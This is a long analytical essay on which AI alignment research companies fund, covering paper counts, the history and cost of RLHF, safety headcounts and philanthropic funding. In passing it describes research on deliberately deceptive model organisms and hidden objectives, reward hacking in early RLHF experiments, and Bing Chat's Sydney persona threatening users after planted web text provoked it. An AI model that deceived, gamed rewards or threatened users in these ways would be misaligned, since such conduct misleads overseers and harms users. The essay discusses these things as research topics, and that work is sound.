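| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts by models to gain power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Get models to report what they have learned accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find ways of building AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
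| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Give a model a bad trait deliberately, to study the trait and its remedies | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability together made up almost two-thirds of the papers. Human feedback alone made up 39%, but that category includes both ordinary RLHF and scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising a model on tasks that its human supervisors can't reliably judge unaided. A paper on making chatbots more polite would count the same as a paper on debate, so the 39% doesn't measure how much of the work was safety-specific.

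### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what reasons companies had to do each kind. They considered whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. They left out the values of founders and staff because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice between topics.

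Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does well on all three. It makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult users or help them commit crimes. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods that are almost ready to use. Debate offers companies much less because it would take years of further work. As in the small version of the invented project, companies pay for the part of a category that their products need.

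Robustness also has commercial value. Microsoft's Bing Chat embarrassed the company when it adopted a persona called Sydney and threatened users. Companies that want to sell AI for surgery or driving may have to prove to regulators that it can handle unusual situations. A more reliable system can also do higher-stakes work, even if its best performance drops a little. Companies may keep some robustness methods secret so that attackers can't study them, so the 13% share could make robustness look more neglected than it is.

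Companies want safety evaluations that let them claim their models are safe, and governments increasingly require such tests, so the worry is less that there will be too few tests than that they will be too easy. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has reason to design a test that its own model will pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests solves only part of the problem, because companies may prefer outsiders who write easier ones. Delaney and colleagues think governments and philanthropists should perhaps pay for independent evaluations however much the companies spend. Their argument is a good answer to the claim in "The Projection Problem" that donors can leave evaluations to the market.

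Companies have the least incentive to research model organisms, such as models deliberately built to be deceptive. Building one may frighten the public and encourage regulators. It may also create evidence that the company knew about a danger, which could count against it in court after an accident. These models are often simpler than the company's best ones, so the work teaches it little about improving its products. One reader objected that the effect on regulation depends on what a company expects to find, because if researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared. This seems right for a company that expects reassuring results, but a company that expects alarming ones still has a reason to avoid the research.

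### Why interpretability is popular

Interpretability had the second-largest share, and the reasons are less clear. Delaney and colleagues thought it would do little for a company's reputation with customers, although it might impress people the company wants to hire. It might help companies comply with rules that require them to explain an AI system's decisions, but it might also make governments more willing to impose such rules. They saw the commercial benefits as indirect, since understanding models better could lead to better designs. They also wondered whether the topic was popular mainly because of Anthropic's history and values. In the text, they credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but their table gives 19.

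One view in online debates is that companies and researchers favour interpretability because it helps capabilities, and that alignment research is drifting towards whatever makes better products. The main example was Hyena, a proposed language model design that drew on interpretability research.

A critic replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. A paper that introduces a new technique is weak evidence that the technique is any good. He thought interpretability was popular because, unlike most research on aligning far more capable systems, it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback that let researchers make progress.

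Other participants thought he was looking for too direct an effect. The work of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, has shaped how many people think about neural networks, and this could have improved capabilities research in ways that nobody can trace. But companies also find it hard to capture a benefit they can't trace. If interpretability mainly helps the whole field think more clearly, companies have less commercial reason to pay for it, just as they underinvest in other research with large spillovers.

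Another suggestion was that the commercial benefit of interpretability comes through hiring. People who work on it learn skills that they can use in well-paid machine learning jobs, so young researchers choose it and companies find the candidates easy to assess. A sceptic agreed that this might attract researchers but doubted that Google DeepMind paid for interpretability to recruit capabilities staff. He guessed that commercial benefits directly justified less than half of what AI companies spend on safety staff who work on preventing AI takeover.

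The critic's explanation, that companies chose interpretability because it is easier to make progress on, seems the most persuasive because it also accounts for the topic's popularity with academics. If it is right, donors should look for important problems where progress is slow and hard to demonstrate, rather than choosing topics for their lack of commercial value. They should also expect many of the projects they fund to fail.

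### Papers that the count missed

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the study had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a short forum post about the study, he listed three missing papers, two blog posts he considered as good as some of the Anthropic work in the data, and two more papers that would count under a broad definition. He also thought the human feedback category was very wide, including almost any paper on later-stage training that mentioned aligning something.

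Oscar Delaney replied that both searches had missed most of these papers because the company's website didn't link to them and their titles lacked the keywords. He decided not to add them, because correcting one company's list by hand would make the comparison inconsistent. He had included Anthropic's informal research updates because Anthropic's website called them papers. That rule was consistent, but it made Anthropic look more productive than a company with a stricter definition of a paper.

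The missing papers make the total for interpretability too low, so they strengthen the finding that companies do a lot of interpretability research. Omissions affect the small categories more, and three overlooked papers would quadruple the count for model organisms. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their count of zero for multi-agent safety understated DeepMind's work, because its tests of cooperation between AI systems hadn't met their criteria. An earlier version of the study had also left out some relevant papers because of a coding error.

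A more complete list would still be a poor measure of the research's quality. Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude for this reason. Ryan Greenblatt, first author of a well-known paper on controlling untrusted AIs, agreed that counting wasn't a good strategy. He thought research outside the companies was competitive with theirs in total and had probably contributed more to safety.

### How the forecast has done

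Delaney and colleagues predicted that company work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would stay limited, and that these topics might progress slowly without governments, philanthropists or academics. They expected somewhat more company research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. One reader asked why control wasn't in the first group, since companies had published nothing on it and seemed to have little incentive to. Delaney and colleagues answered that nothing about control conflicts with companies' interests, so companies might take it up once outsiders had shown that it worked. If so, a donor could have a large effect by funding the first demonstration and letting companies pay for later work.

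The forecast about model organisms now looks too pessimistic. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described a model they had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective, so that other teams could practise finding it. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that training a model to give bad advice on one narrow subject could make it misbehave much more widely. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for Anthropic's work, noting that its researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue whatever the incentives. OpenAI's work is harder to reconcile with their analysis. OpenAI may have done it because a company whose ordinary training might accidentally produce such behaviour needs to understand it for the sake of its products. A few prominent papers aren't enough to establish whether the topic's share has grown. That would require repeating the count with the same search.

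Delaney and colleagues expected companies to face opposing pressures on multi-agent safety. Companies that sell AI agents need them to work well with other companies' agents, but they would have less reason to prevent accidents that several systems cause together, because it is hard to say whose fault those accidents are. DeepMind researchers have continued to write about the risks of large numbers of interacting agents, which fits the study's account of DeepMind's interest in the topic better than its count of zero published papers.

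The prediction about safety by design seems to have held up best. This category includes attempts to build AI with mathematical proofs of safety. Such work would replace or substantially change deep learning, which the leading companies still use to build their products. An alternative would be expensive to develop and might be less capable at first, so a company in a race has a strong incentive to leave it to others. But the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million towards a programme on mathematically guaranteed safety, and a donor deciding whether safety by design is neglected would have to count that funding too.

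## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a test case

RLHF is now a routine part of making AI products. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, treats it as an ordinary step in building an assistant. So companies want at least one technique from alignment research. It's harder to say whether any company would have paid for RLHF in 2017, before anyone had shown that it could work on difficult tasks.

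### From backflips to summaries

Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He recalls that most machine learning researchers he had talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on people's judgements was impractical. A system learning a video game may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to grade all of it would be unaffordable.

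Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) that a small amount of human grading could be enough to train an AI system. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A reward model learned from their choices and graded everything else, so people judged less than 1% of what the system did. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results almost as good as training on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which it's unclear how to write a scoring rule. They estimated that an Atari run with 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage and $25 in computing.

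When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human demonstrations to the comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and their systems did better than imitation alone in seven of nine games. They too found reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task.

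Applying RLHF to language models took longer than Christiano expected. A prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish in the first half of 2018, but a team under Geoffrey Irving completed the work in 2019. Irving and Christiano both saw RLHF as a first step. Irving wanted to go on to debate, and Christiano was interested in other ways of using AI to help people supervise AI.

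After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which produced the summarising project that Cotra later used as her example. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected almost 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then asked raters to choose between a model's summary and the original poster's own. Raters preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when the model had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned from human feedback, but only 43% of the time when it was ten times bigger and had only learned to imitate people's summaries.

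Some of this advantage came from longer summaries. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between human feedback and imitation. The method was also expensive. Training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (one specialised processor running for 320 days), and the raters put in thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues therefore couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries for a model to imitate. Their experiment shows that RLHF worked very well, but it didn't test whether RLHF was better than spending the same money on examples.

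"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives long-term safety as part of the reason for the work. A reader can catch a false summary by checking the original post, but mistakes by more capable systems may be harder to spot and do more damage. In the experiments, too much training against the reward model made the summaries worse, until people tended to dislike the ones it scored highly. A company could avoid this problem by stopping the training earlier, but a safety researcher would want to know what happens when nobody can tell that the answers are getting worse.

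### InstructGPT and its alignment tax

By this point the method looked ready for products, and some of Christiano's team started applying it to them. This led to InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 versions that Ouyang and colleagues trained to follow instructions. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 requests, and the final stage of training used 31,000 requests from customers.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers put a few examples in GPT-3's prompt to show it how to follow instructions. Part of InstructGPT's advantage over the original GPT-3 therefore reflects a weak baseline. A better test of RLHF itself compares InstructGPT with a model trained only on human demonstrations.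 In that comparison, raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

The extra training took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. The original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the training on demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that does a million billion calculations a second for a day. These figures leave out the contractors' pay, the researchers' salaries and the years of earlier work, but Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was then a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. In this case the alignment method was the cheaper way to please customers, whereas Cotra had worried that a company would simply train a bigger model instead.

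RLHF did come with an alignment tax. InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including questions about a passage of text and translation from French to English. The researchers reduced the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. The full version of the method trains the model to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*))] + *γ* E[log *π*(*z*)].

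Here *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the model after training on the demonstrations, and *z* is a piece of ordinary text from the original training data. The first term is the reward model's score. The *β* term penalises the model for drifting from *π*₀, and the *γ* term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well.

With *γ* at zero, the model had the full alignment tax. Raising *γ* reduced the performance losses on every test, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. It still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two sets of reading questions. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. Raising *β* instead lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

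Ouyang and colleagues warn that developers may not adopt a method with a high alignment tax. RLHF was unusually easy for companies to accept because its tax was low and customers would notice its effects.

The researchers also left some problems for later. During training they put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful, because teaching a model when to refuse raised difficult design questions. Their models usually did what they were told, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text. It was also no less biased on the tests they used, and it sometimes accepted false premises, such as when it explained why it's important to eat socks after meditating. These gaps suggest that the first commercial version of an alignment method will mostly fix what customers complain about. They don't prove that a company would neglect the other problems, since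 OpenAI planned to work on refusals next.

### Would someone else have done it?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Commercial interest in training assistants was obvious after that, and the training datasets have grown. *From Tokens To Agents* contrasts InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations with the millions of examples, some written by AI, that developers often use now.

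But this demand appeared after the method had worked. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit that depended on donations, and the method's results were in simulated backflips and Atari games. Christiano says his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially. ChatGPT's success is therefore good evidence that companies will pay to use and improve a proven alignment method, but much weaker evidence that they would have paid for the five years of research before it.

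Nobody in this dispute seems to think RLHF would never have happened. Cotra guessed a delay of about a year, and Christiano himself says somebody was definitely going to do it sooner or later.

The earlier literature supports them by showing that the idea of training on human feedback would have survived if Christiano had worked on something else. Christiano and colleagues list ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors. Their contribution was to make it work with deep learning on much harder tasks. Stiennon and colleagues note that engineers had long used people's clicks to train search engines to rank results. They also cite a 2019 paper by Florian Böhm and co-authors, a separate group, who learned a reward function from human ratings of news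 summaries and used it to train a summariser. Other researchers had used human feedback for translation and dialogue.

Christiano also argues that OpenAI would have built something like ChatGPT without his work. He thinks that John Schulman's team built it, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success and either used RLHF or found something equally good. A critic of Christiano's work was unconvinced because Schulman cared about safety too. According to the critic, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF by the time ChatGPT appeared, and many of the same people worked there by then. The critic wanted to see a company do it without influence from Christiano or his colleagues.

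That is a fair test, and RLHF doesn't clearly pass it. The work of Böhm's group shows that outsiders could think of the method and try it on a small scale, but it doesn't show that a company would have spent years making it good enough for a general assistant. But companies had less reason to try before GPT-3, because the models were too weak to make good assistants however people trained them. A company starting in 2021 would have had better models and an obvious use for the method. It would still have had to build the infrastructure, and Christiano's plans for language models took about two and a half times as long as he expected. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, though this can only be a guess.

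### The $10 billion argument

Some people in the safety community think RLHF did more harm than good because it made AI more profitable. In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work from 2017 to 2020. He wrote that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' revenue, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He later added a wild guess that his RLHF and early language model work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

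The same critic was surprised to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He credited RLHF with most of that success and thought it was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but part of the disagreement was about definitions. The critic was comparing the figure with total AI investment in 2023, which he roughly guessed at $200 billion to $500 billion, so he meant an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly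 into building powerful AI and that the race might make things much worse.

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic later put RLHF's share at half or more. If it was half, the critic's estimate implies a speed-up of four to eight weeks from RLHF, and Christiano's implies half a week to two weeks. Both would be lower after allowing for the chance that another team would soon have done the same thing. Christiano thought it made more sense to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long, than to count all of it as new.

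He also doubted that RLHF deserved half the credit. ChatGPT was easy to try, ordinary users could talk to it directly, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a version trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Another participant agreed that the free chat interface mattered most. Someone else had tried similar conversations with an earlier model and found ChatGPT much better on its first day.

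The experiments partly support each side. People preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time over those of a model trained on demonstrations alone, which suggests that imitation was clearly worse, at least for typical requests. But InstructGPT had also learned from many thousands of extra human judgements, and a company without RLHF could have spent that money on more demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues had been unable to afford that comparison. OpenAI had also sold two successive models, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them. Others noted that their training data might also have differed.

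The critic thought that Bing Chat, with its threatening Sydney persona, helped his case. One guess was that Microsoft had trained it by ordinary imitation of dialogues instead of RLHF, and the critic considered the result unfit to sell. If that guess was right, RLHF may matter more for preventing embarrassing answers than for improving the average one. However, one person replied that poor training was to blame, since earlier models without RLHF hadn't repeated themselves as Bing Chat did. Bing Chat could also search the web, where users were planting text to provoke it.

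Another participant argued that Christiano's defence undermined itself. If others would have done RLHF anyway, then his work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, then it was harmful because it sped up AI. Christiano answered that most research has an effect by getting things done sooner and in a different way. He added that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

His answer is strongest if his work brought the safety benefit forward by more than the commercial one. Suppose, with invented dates, that his team made RLHF practical in 2020 and companies first had a good use for it in 2022. Without him, a company would have started developing it in 2022 and finished in 2023. His work would then have given safety researchers three extra years to study the method, but brought it to products only one year earlier. Cotra's single estimate of a year doesn't distinguish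 between these effects.

But those extra years are valuable only if researchers can use them. Christiano had wanted to move on to debate and to methods that split a hard task into easier parts. He expected these to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, and now thinks he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working on later models. It might therefore have been better to let others develop RLHF and spend the time on research that small models could support. Christiano considers this the most compelling argument against his work's impact, and it seems stronger than the $10 billion argument because it doesn't rely on a guess about investment.

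### What to leave to companies

In a separate online discussion, one participant suggested that companies will train AI on human feedback anyway, so capabilities researchers can work out how to do it. Safety researchers have limited time, he said, and should look for ways RLHF could fail, such as teaching a model merely to win approval, and try to fix them. He added that he hadn't thought about it much and didn't really hold this view.

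The person he was talking to agreed with it as a general rule but mentioned exceptions. Research on RLHF could be important enough to be worth doing even if it was less neglected. Safety researchers might also do versions of it that companies wouldn't. For example, Redwood Research, a safety organisation, tried to make a reward model that almost never missed a bad answer. A company may stop long before that, because an ordinary product can tolerate some errors.

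He also thought that RLHF's success was good news for safety. A decade earlier, people had worried about how anyone could write human values into a reward function by hand. Now everyone expected companies to learn the reward from people's judgements, and safety researchers seemed to have made that happen sooner. On this view, the world benefited when companies copied the method, because they adopted something safer than they might have used otherwise.

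Whether RLHF is safer depends on what developers would have used instead. It is probably an improvement on a crude handwritten score, but the likely alternative for language models was imitation, which some safety researchers consider less risky. They argue that a model trained to predict human writing stays closer to human behaviour, while one trained for high ratings may learn to mislead the raters. Christiano thinks RLHF is probably no more dangerous than imitation at the same level of usefulness, but he is unsure. Others worry that RLHF hides a model's problems by training it to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano replies that developers would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still train a model without RLHF when they want to study its problems.

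Christiano accepts much of the advice to leave product needs to companies. He says improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. The work he recommends includes preventing failures too rare to show up in the training data, getting correct answers where people can't easily judge them, and finding cases where a model has information that its answers to users leave out.

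The advice would have been difficult to follow in 2017, though. Most researchers Christiano knew thought that RLHF was impractical, so a donor looking for work that companies would neglect could reasonably have funded it, while a donor who foresaw ChatGPT might not have. To follow the advice today, a donor has to guess which safety methods will become useful in products. Debate could be one of them if it starts to work well on larger models.

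## Counts of papers, people and money

A donor who wants to use the 1/*R* rule needs a figure for *R*, the resources that alignment already gets. People have estimated it by counting papers, researchers and dollars. Their totals differ widely, mainly because they disagree about which work counts as alignment and because companies keep much of their work private.

### Papers from companies and universities

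*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a public database of research. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues added papers from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, partly by reusing the list from the 80-paper study of three AI companies. Any similarity between the two studies' findings about what companies research is therefore partly due to shared data.

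Strauss and colleagues picked out research on safety and reliability in two steps. A keyword search removed about half of the papers, keeping those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" or "trust". An OpenAI language model then rejected roughly two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its number of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

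On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The share is probably lower for AI research as a whole, since these are leading institutions in the part of AI that people worry about most. The definition is also broad, and includes privacy, bias and ordinary performance testing.

Companies concentrated on the alignment and testing categories, which both grew quickly. Their interest in ethics and bias faded until only academics still worked on it, according to Strauss and colleagues. Companies also published little on policy, on AI agents, or on how products affect people after release. The growth in alignment papers fits the view that companies pay for alignment research. It doesn't show how much of that research is specific to safety, because the category covers making a model helpful as well as stopping it from deceiving people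 or seeking power.

A separate keyword search for eight risky subjects is more informative. The counts below are adjusted for authorship.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
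| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper. The two groups published nearly equal numbers of papers on accuracy, so companies did about twice their usual share there. They did much less than their share on misinformation and medicine. This roughly fits the economic argument, because customers complain about wrong answers and broken code, while most victims of misinformation never bought the product. However, the numbers are small and the search was crude. Its terms included "reward hacking" but not "specification gaming", which many researchers use for much the same thing.

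Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on concern about existential risk, which they think makes researchers treat the model itself as the danger and overlook the products built on it. Cotra, who wanted more alignment research, would see the same figures differently. Strauss and colleagues think companies already give alignment a lot of attention compared with harms that are happening now. Counting papers can't settle this disagreement, because people first have to agree on which harms matter most.

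### What companies don't publish

Published papers are a biased sample of what companies do. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Their database also left out the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, so their citation totals understate OpenAI's influence.

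For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's, and used a Google model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic. This surprised him, given Anthropic's reputation.

Readers soon pointed out that Finke hadn't searched a separate website where Anthropic posts many of its alignment results, so his measure made safety's share of Anthropic's research look too low. One reader objected more fundamentally that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best language models more capable. This makes safety's share look too high, and nobody can work out from publications what fraction of the effort on those models goes to safety. The comparison is even harder for DeepMind, which publishes a lot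 of scientific work unrelated to chatbots. Finke himself called the link between his measure and what he cared about dubious.

A technique's success can also distort the count. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a hand-built history of the field up to June 2026, found 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The increase came after RLHF had become standard practice in machine learning. Including those papers makes alignment research appear to be booming, but leaving them out drops a technique from the field just when companies adopt it. A donor seems better served by leaving them out, since few of those 1,777 papers needed a donor's help. But doing so would also remove the 2017 paper that started this line of work from the record of what donors might usefully have funded.

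### How many people work on alignment

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He looked at the staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications of 70 technical organisations, then made an intuitive guess at the headcount of each.

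Readers thought some of the guesses were low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the data. The author had included only teams he knew to be working full-time on safety, so the estimate leaves out, for example, a company researcher who spends half the week on it. Another reader noticed that each new version of the estimate had also raised the numbers for earlier years. If that pattern continued, the true figure for 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200 people.

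The author replied that he had changed his method. The new version assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now, which overstates past staff numbers. It also understates growth, because the total can rise only when somebody founds a new organisation. The fitted curve gives growth of 21% a year, while growing from 300 people to 600 in three years requires 26% a year.

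Newspapers have tried to count safety staff at AI companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) reported a total of 373 people, or about 3.4% of the staff at four companies. Reports put xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at roughly 200, so the average hides a large difference between companies. It's also unclear which jobs count. People who remove abusive accounts and people who study deceptive models may both have "safety" in their job titles, but a company can't run its product for long without the first group.

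Much bigger disagreements come from definitions. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post by two people who work on AI safety, claimed that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. They had been talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community did this. They could name only the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which follows Paul Christiano's line of theoretical research, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of DeepMind and some scattered individuals. They left out most people who test models for dangerous abilities, study how models become misaligned or make current models behave well, though they allowed that some of this work might help.

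One person replied that a few hundred people were probably doing direct alignment work, including research on supervising models, how they generalise from training and what happens inside them. The person thought ARC was doing some of the most promising work on methods that would keep working however capable AI became, and that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrated such work. But the person also thought it stretched the definition of alignment to exclude gradual improvements to existing methods, and that it would be a huge mistake to conclude that these improvements didn't help.

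Another reader asked why ARC's ambitious attempt to understand models should count when interpretability research on existing models didn't. The same reader pointed out that people who make a company's product more honest are learning about scalable oversight, even if they can't publish what they learn. Someone else guessed that the post's reasoning was that researchers who want to fix today's models will choose whatever works on them, and that the easiest fixes may work only because the models are weak. That reader wasn't sure how much of this reasoning to accept.

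A commenter also distinguished two goals that the post had conflated. The first is a method that works at any level of ability. The second is a method that works on the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. The commenter thought the second might be much easier to achieve and could be enough. Debate, which the post had included, does not meet the first goal.

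Suppose that 30 people meet the strictest definition, 300 meet the middle one and 600 do technical safety work of any kind. One extra researcher then increases the total by 3.3%, 0.33% or 0.17%, depending on the definition. But given 80,000 Hours' warning about narrow definitions, that researcher is 20 times as valuable under the strict definition only if work on current models contributes almost nothing to the eventual solution. The low count in the *PSA* post comes from leaving out most work on current models, so the post gives no reason to think that such work is neglected.

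A headcount also gives a beginner the same weight as an experienced research leader. Fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, several times the number of full-time technical researchers in the 2025 estimate. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations still struggle to find senior people who can supervise the newcomers, so a donor may do more good by paying for one good research manager than for another training course. This fits Cotra's view that newcomers need experienced people to learn from, although it suggests that the field has become crowded with beginners and is still short of senior people.

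### Philanthropic, government and private money

Charitable funding has grown greatly since Cotra guessed in 2021 that alignment research other than human feedback received tens of millions of dollars a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks the main donors, of which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked) is by far the largest. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people). It planned to give $1 billion in 2026 for all catastrophic risks, not only AI.

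Other donors gave much less. The adviser Longview Philanthropy directed more than $75 million in 2025, including money for other causes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million. The main funders' totals for the year add up to a little over $500 million, but this counts some money twice because funders give to each other. Adding the income of the organisations they support would double-count even more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organisation's supporters.

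Most of these figures are for AI safety in general, so a donor can't count the whole $500 million as alignment money in the formula. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, fieldbuilding is the largest category among grants that could be listed individually, at $326 million, while interpretability received only about $1 million in such grants. Yet the number of interpretability papers rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, so the research must have had other funding. Companies and universities employ many interpretability researchers, and large general grants to an organisation may not show up under the topic. A donor who looked only at the $1 million would think interpretability was far more neglected than it is.

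The same history reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its list of grants includes $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and funds research, and $74 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. But the whole list comes to about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone. The author left out donors' annual totals to avoid counting the same grants twice, which also excluded many philanthropic grants. Governments have become major funders, but they probably appear to have overtaken philanthropy mainly because their grants are easier to find.

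The clearest funding figure for alignment alone comes from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads. When the institute announced the project's first 60 grants, it reported total funding of £27 million, up from just over £15 million at the launch in July 2025. Governments, charities and AI companies all contributed. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a Canadian contribution that gives four research projects up to $165,000 a year each. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the backers, so some commercial money for alignment already goes to researchers outside those companies.

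Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. They expect a return, so this money is evidence about what they think customers will buy.

| Money | Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $34 million | 2025 | Mostly reducing extreme risks from AI | Manifund |
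| Government, charity and company money for the Alignment Project | £27 million | Since July 2025 | Alignment research | UK AI Security Institute |
| Investment in start-ups | about $268 million | To June 2026 | Shares in companies with safety products | *A genealogy of AI safety* |

This table's biggest gap is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. If each of the 373 people in the newspaper tally cost $1 million a year (an invented figure) in pay and computing, companies would be spending about $370 million, slightly more than Coefficient committed in 2025. The true amount could be several times higher or lower, depending on which jobs count and how much computing each researcher uses.

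### Which safety services customers buy

*What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), from the market-research site New Market Pitch, counts nine investments in AI safety companies in part of 2026. Three were in platforms that help businesses manage the risks of AI, but these received only 9.3% of the money. Larger sums went to companies that evaluate, interpret or monitor models. About 91% of the money went to companies that had raised money before. With only nine deals, one large investment could change these shares greatly, so they are a rough guide at best.

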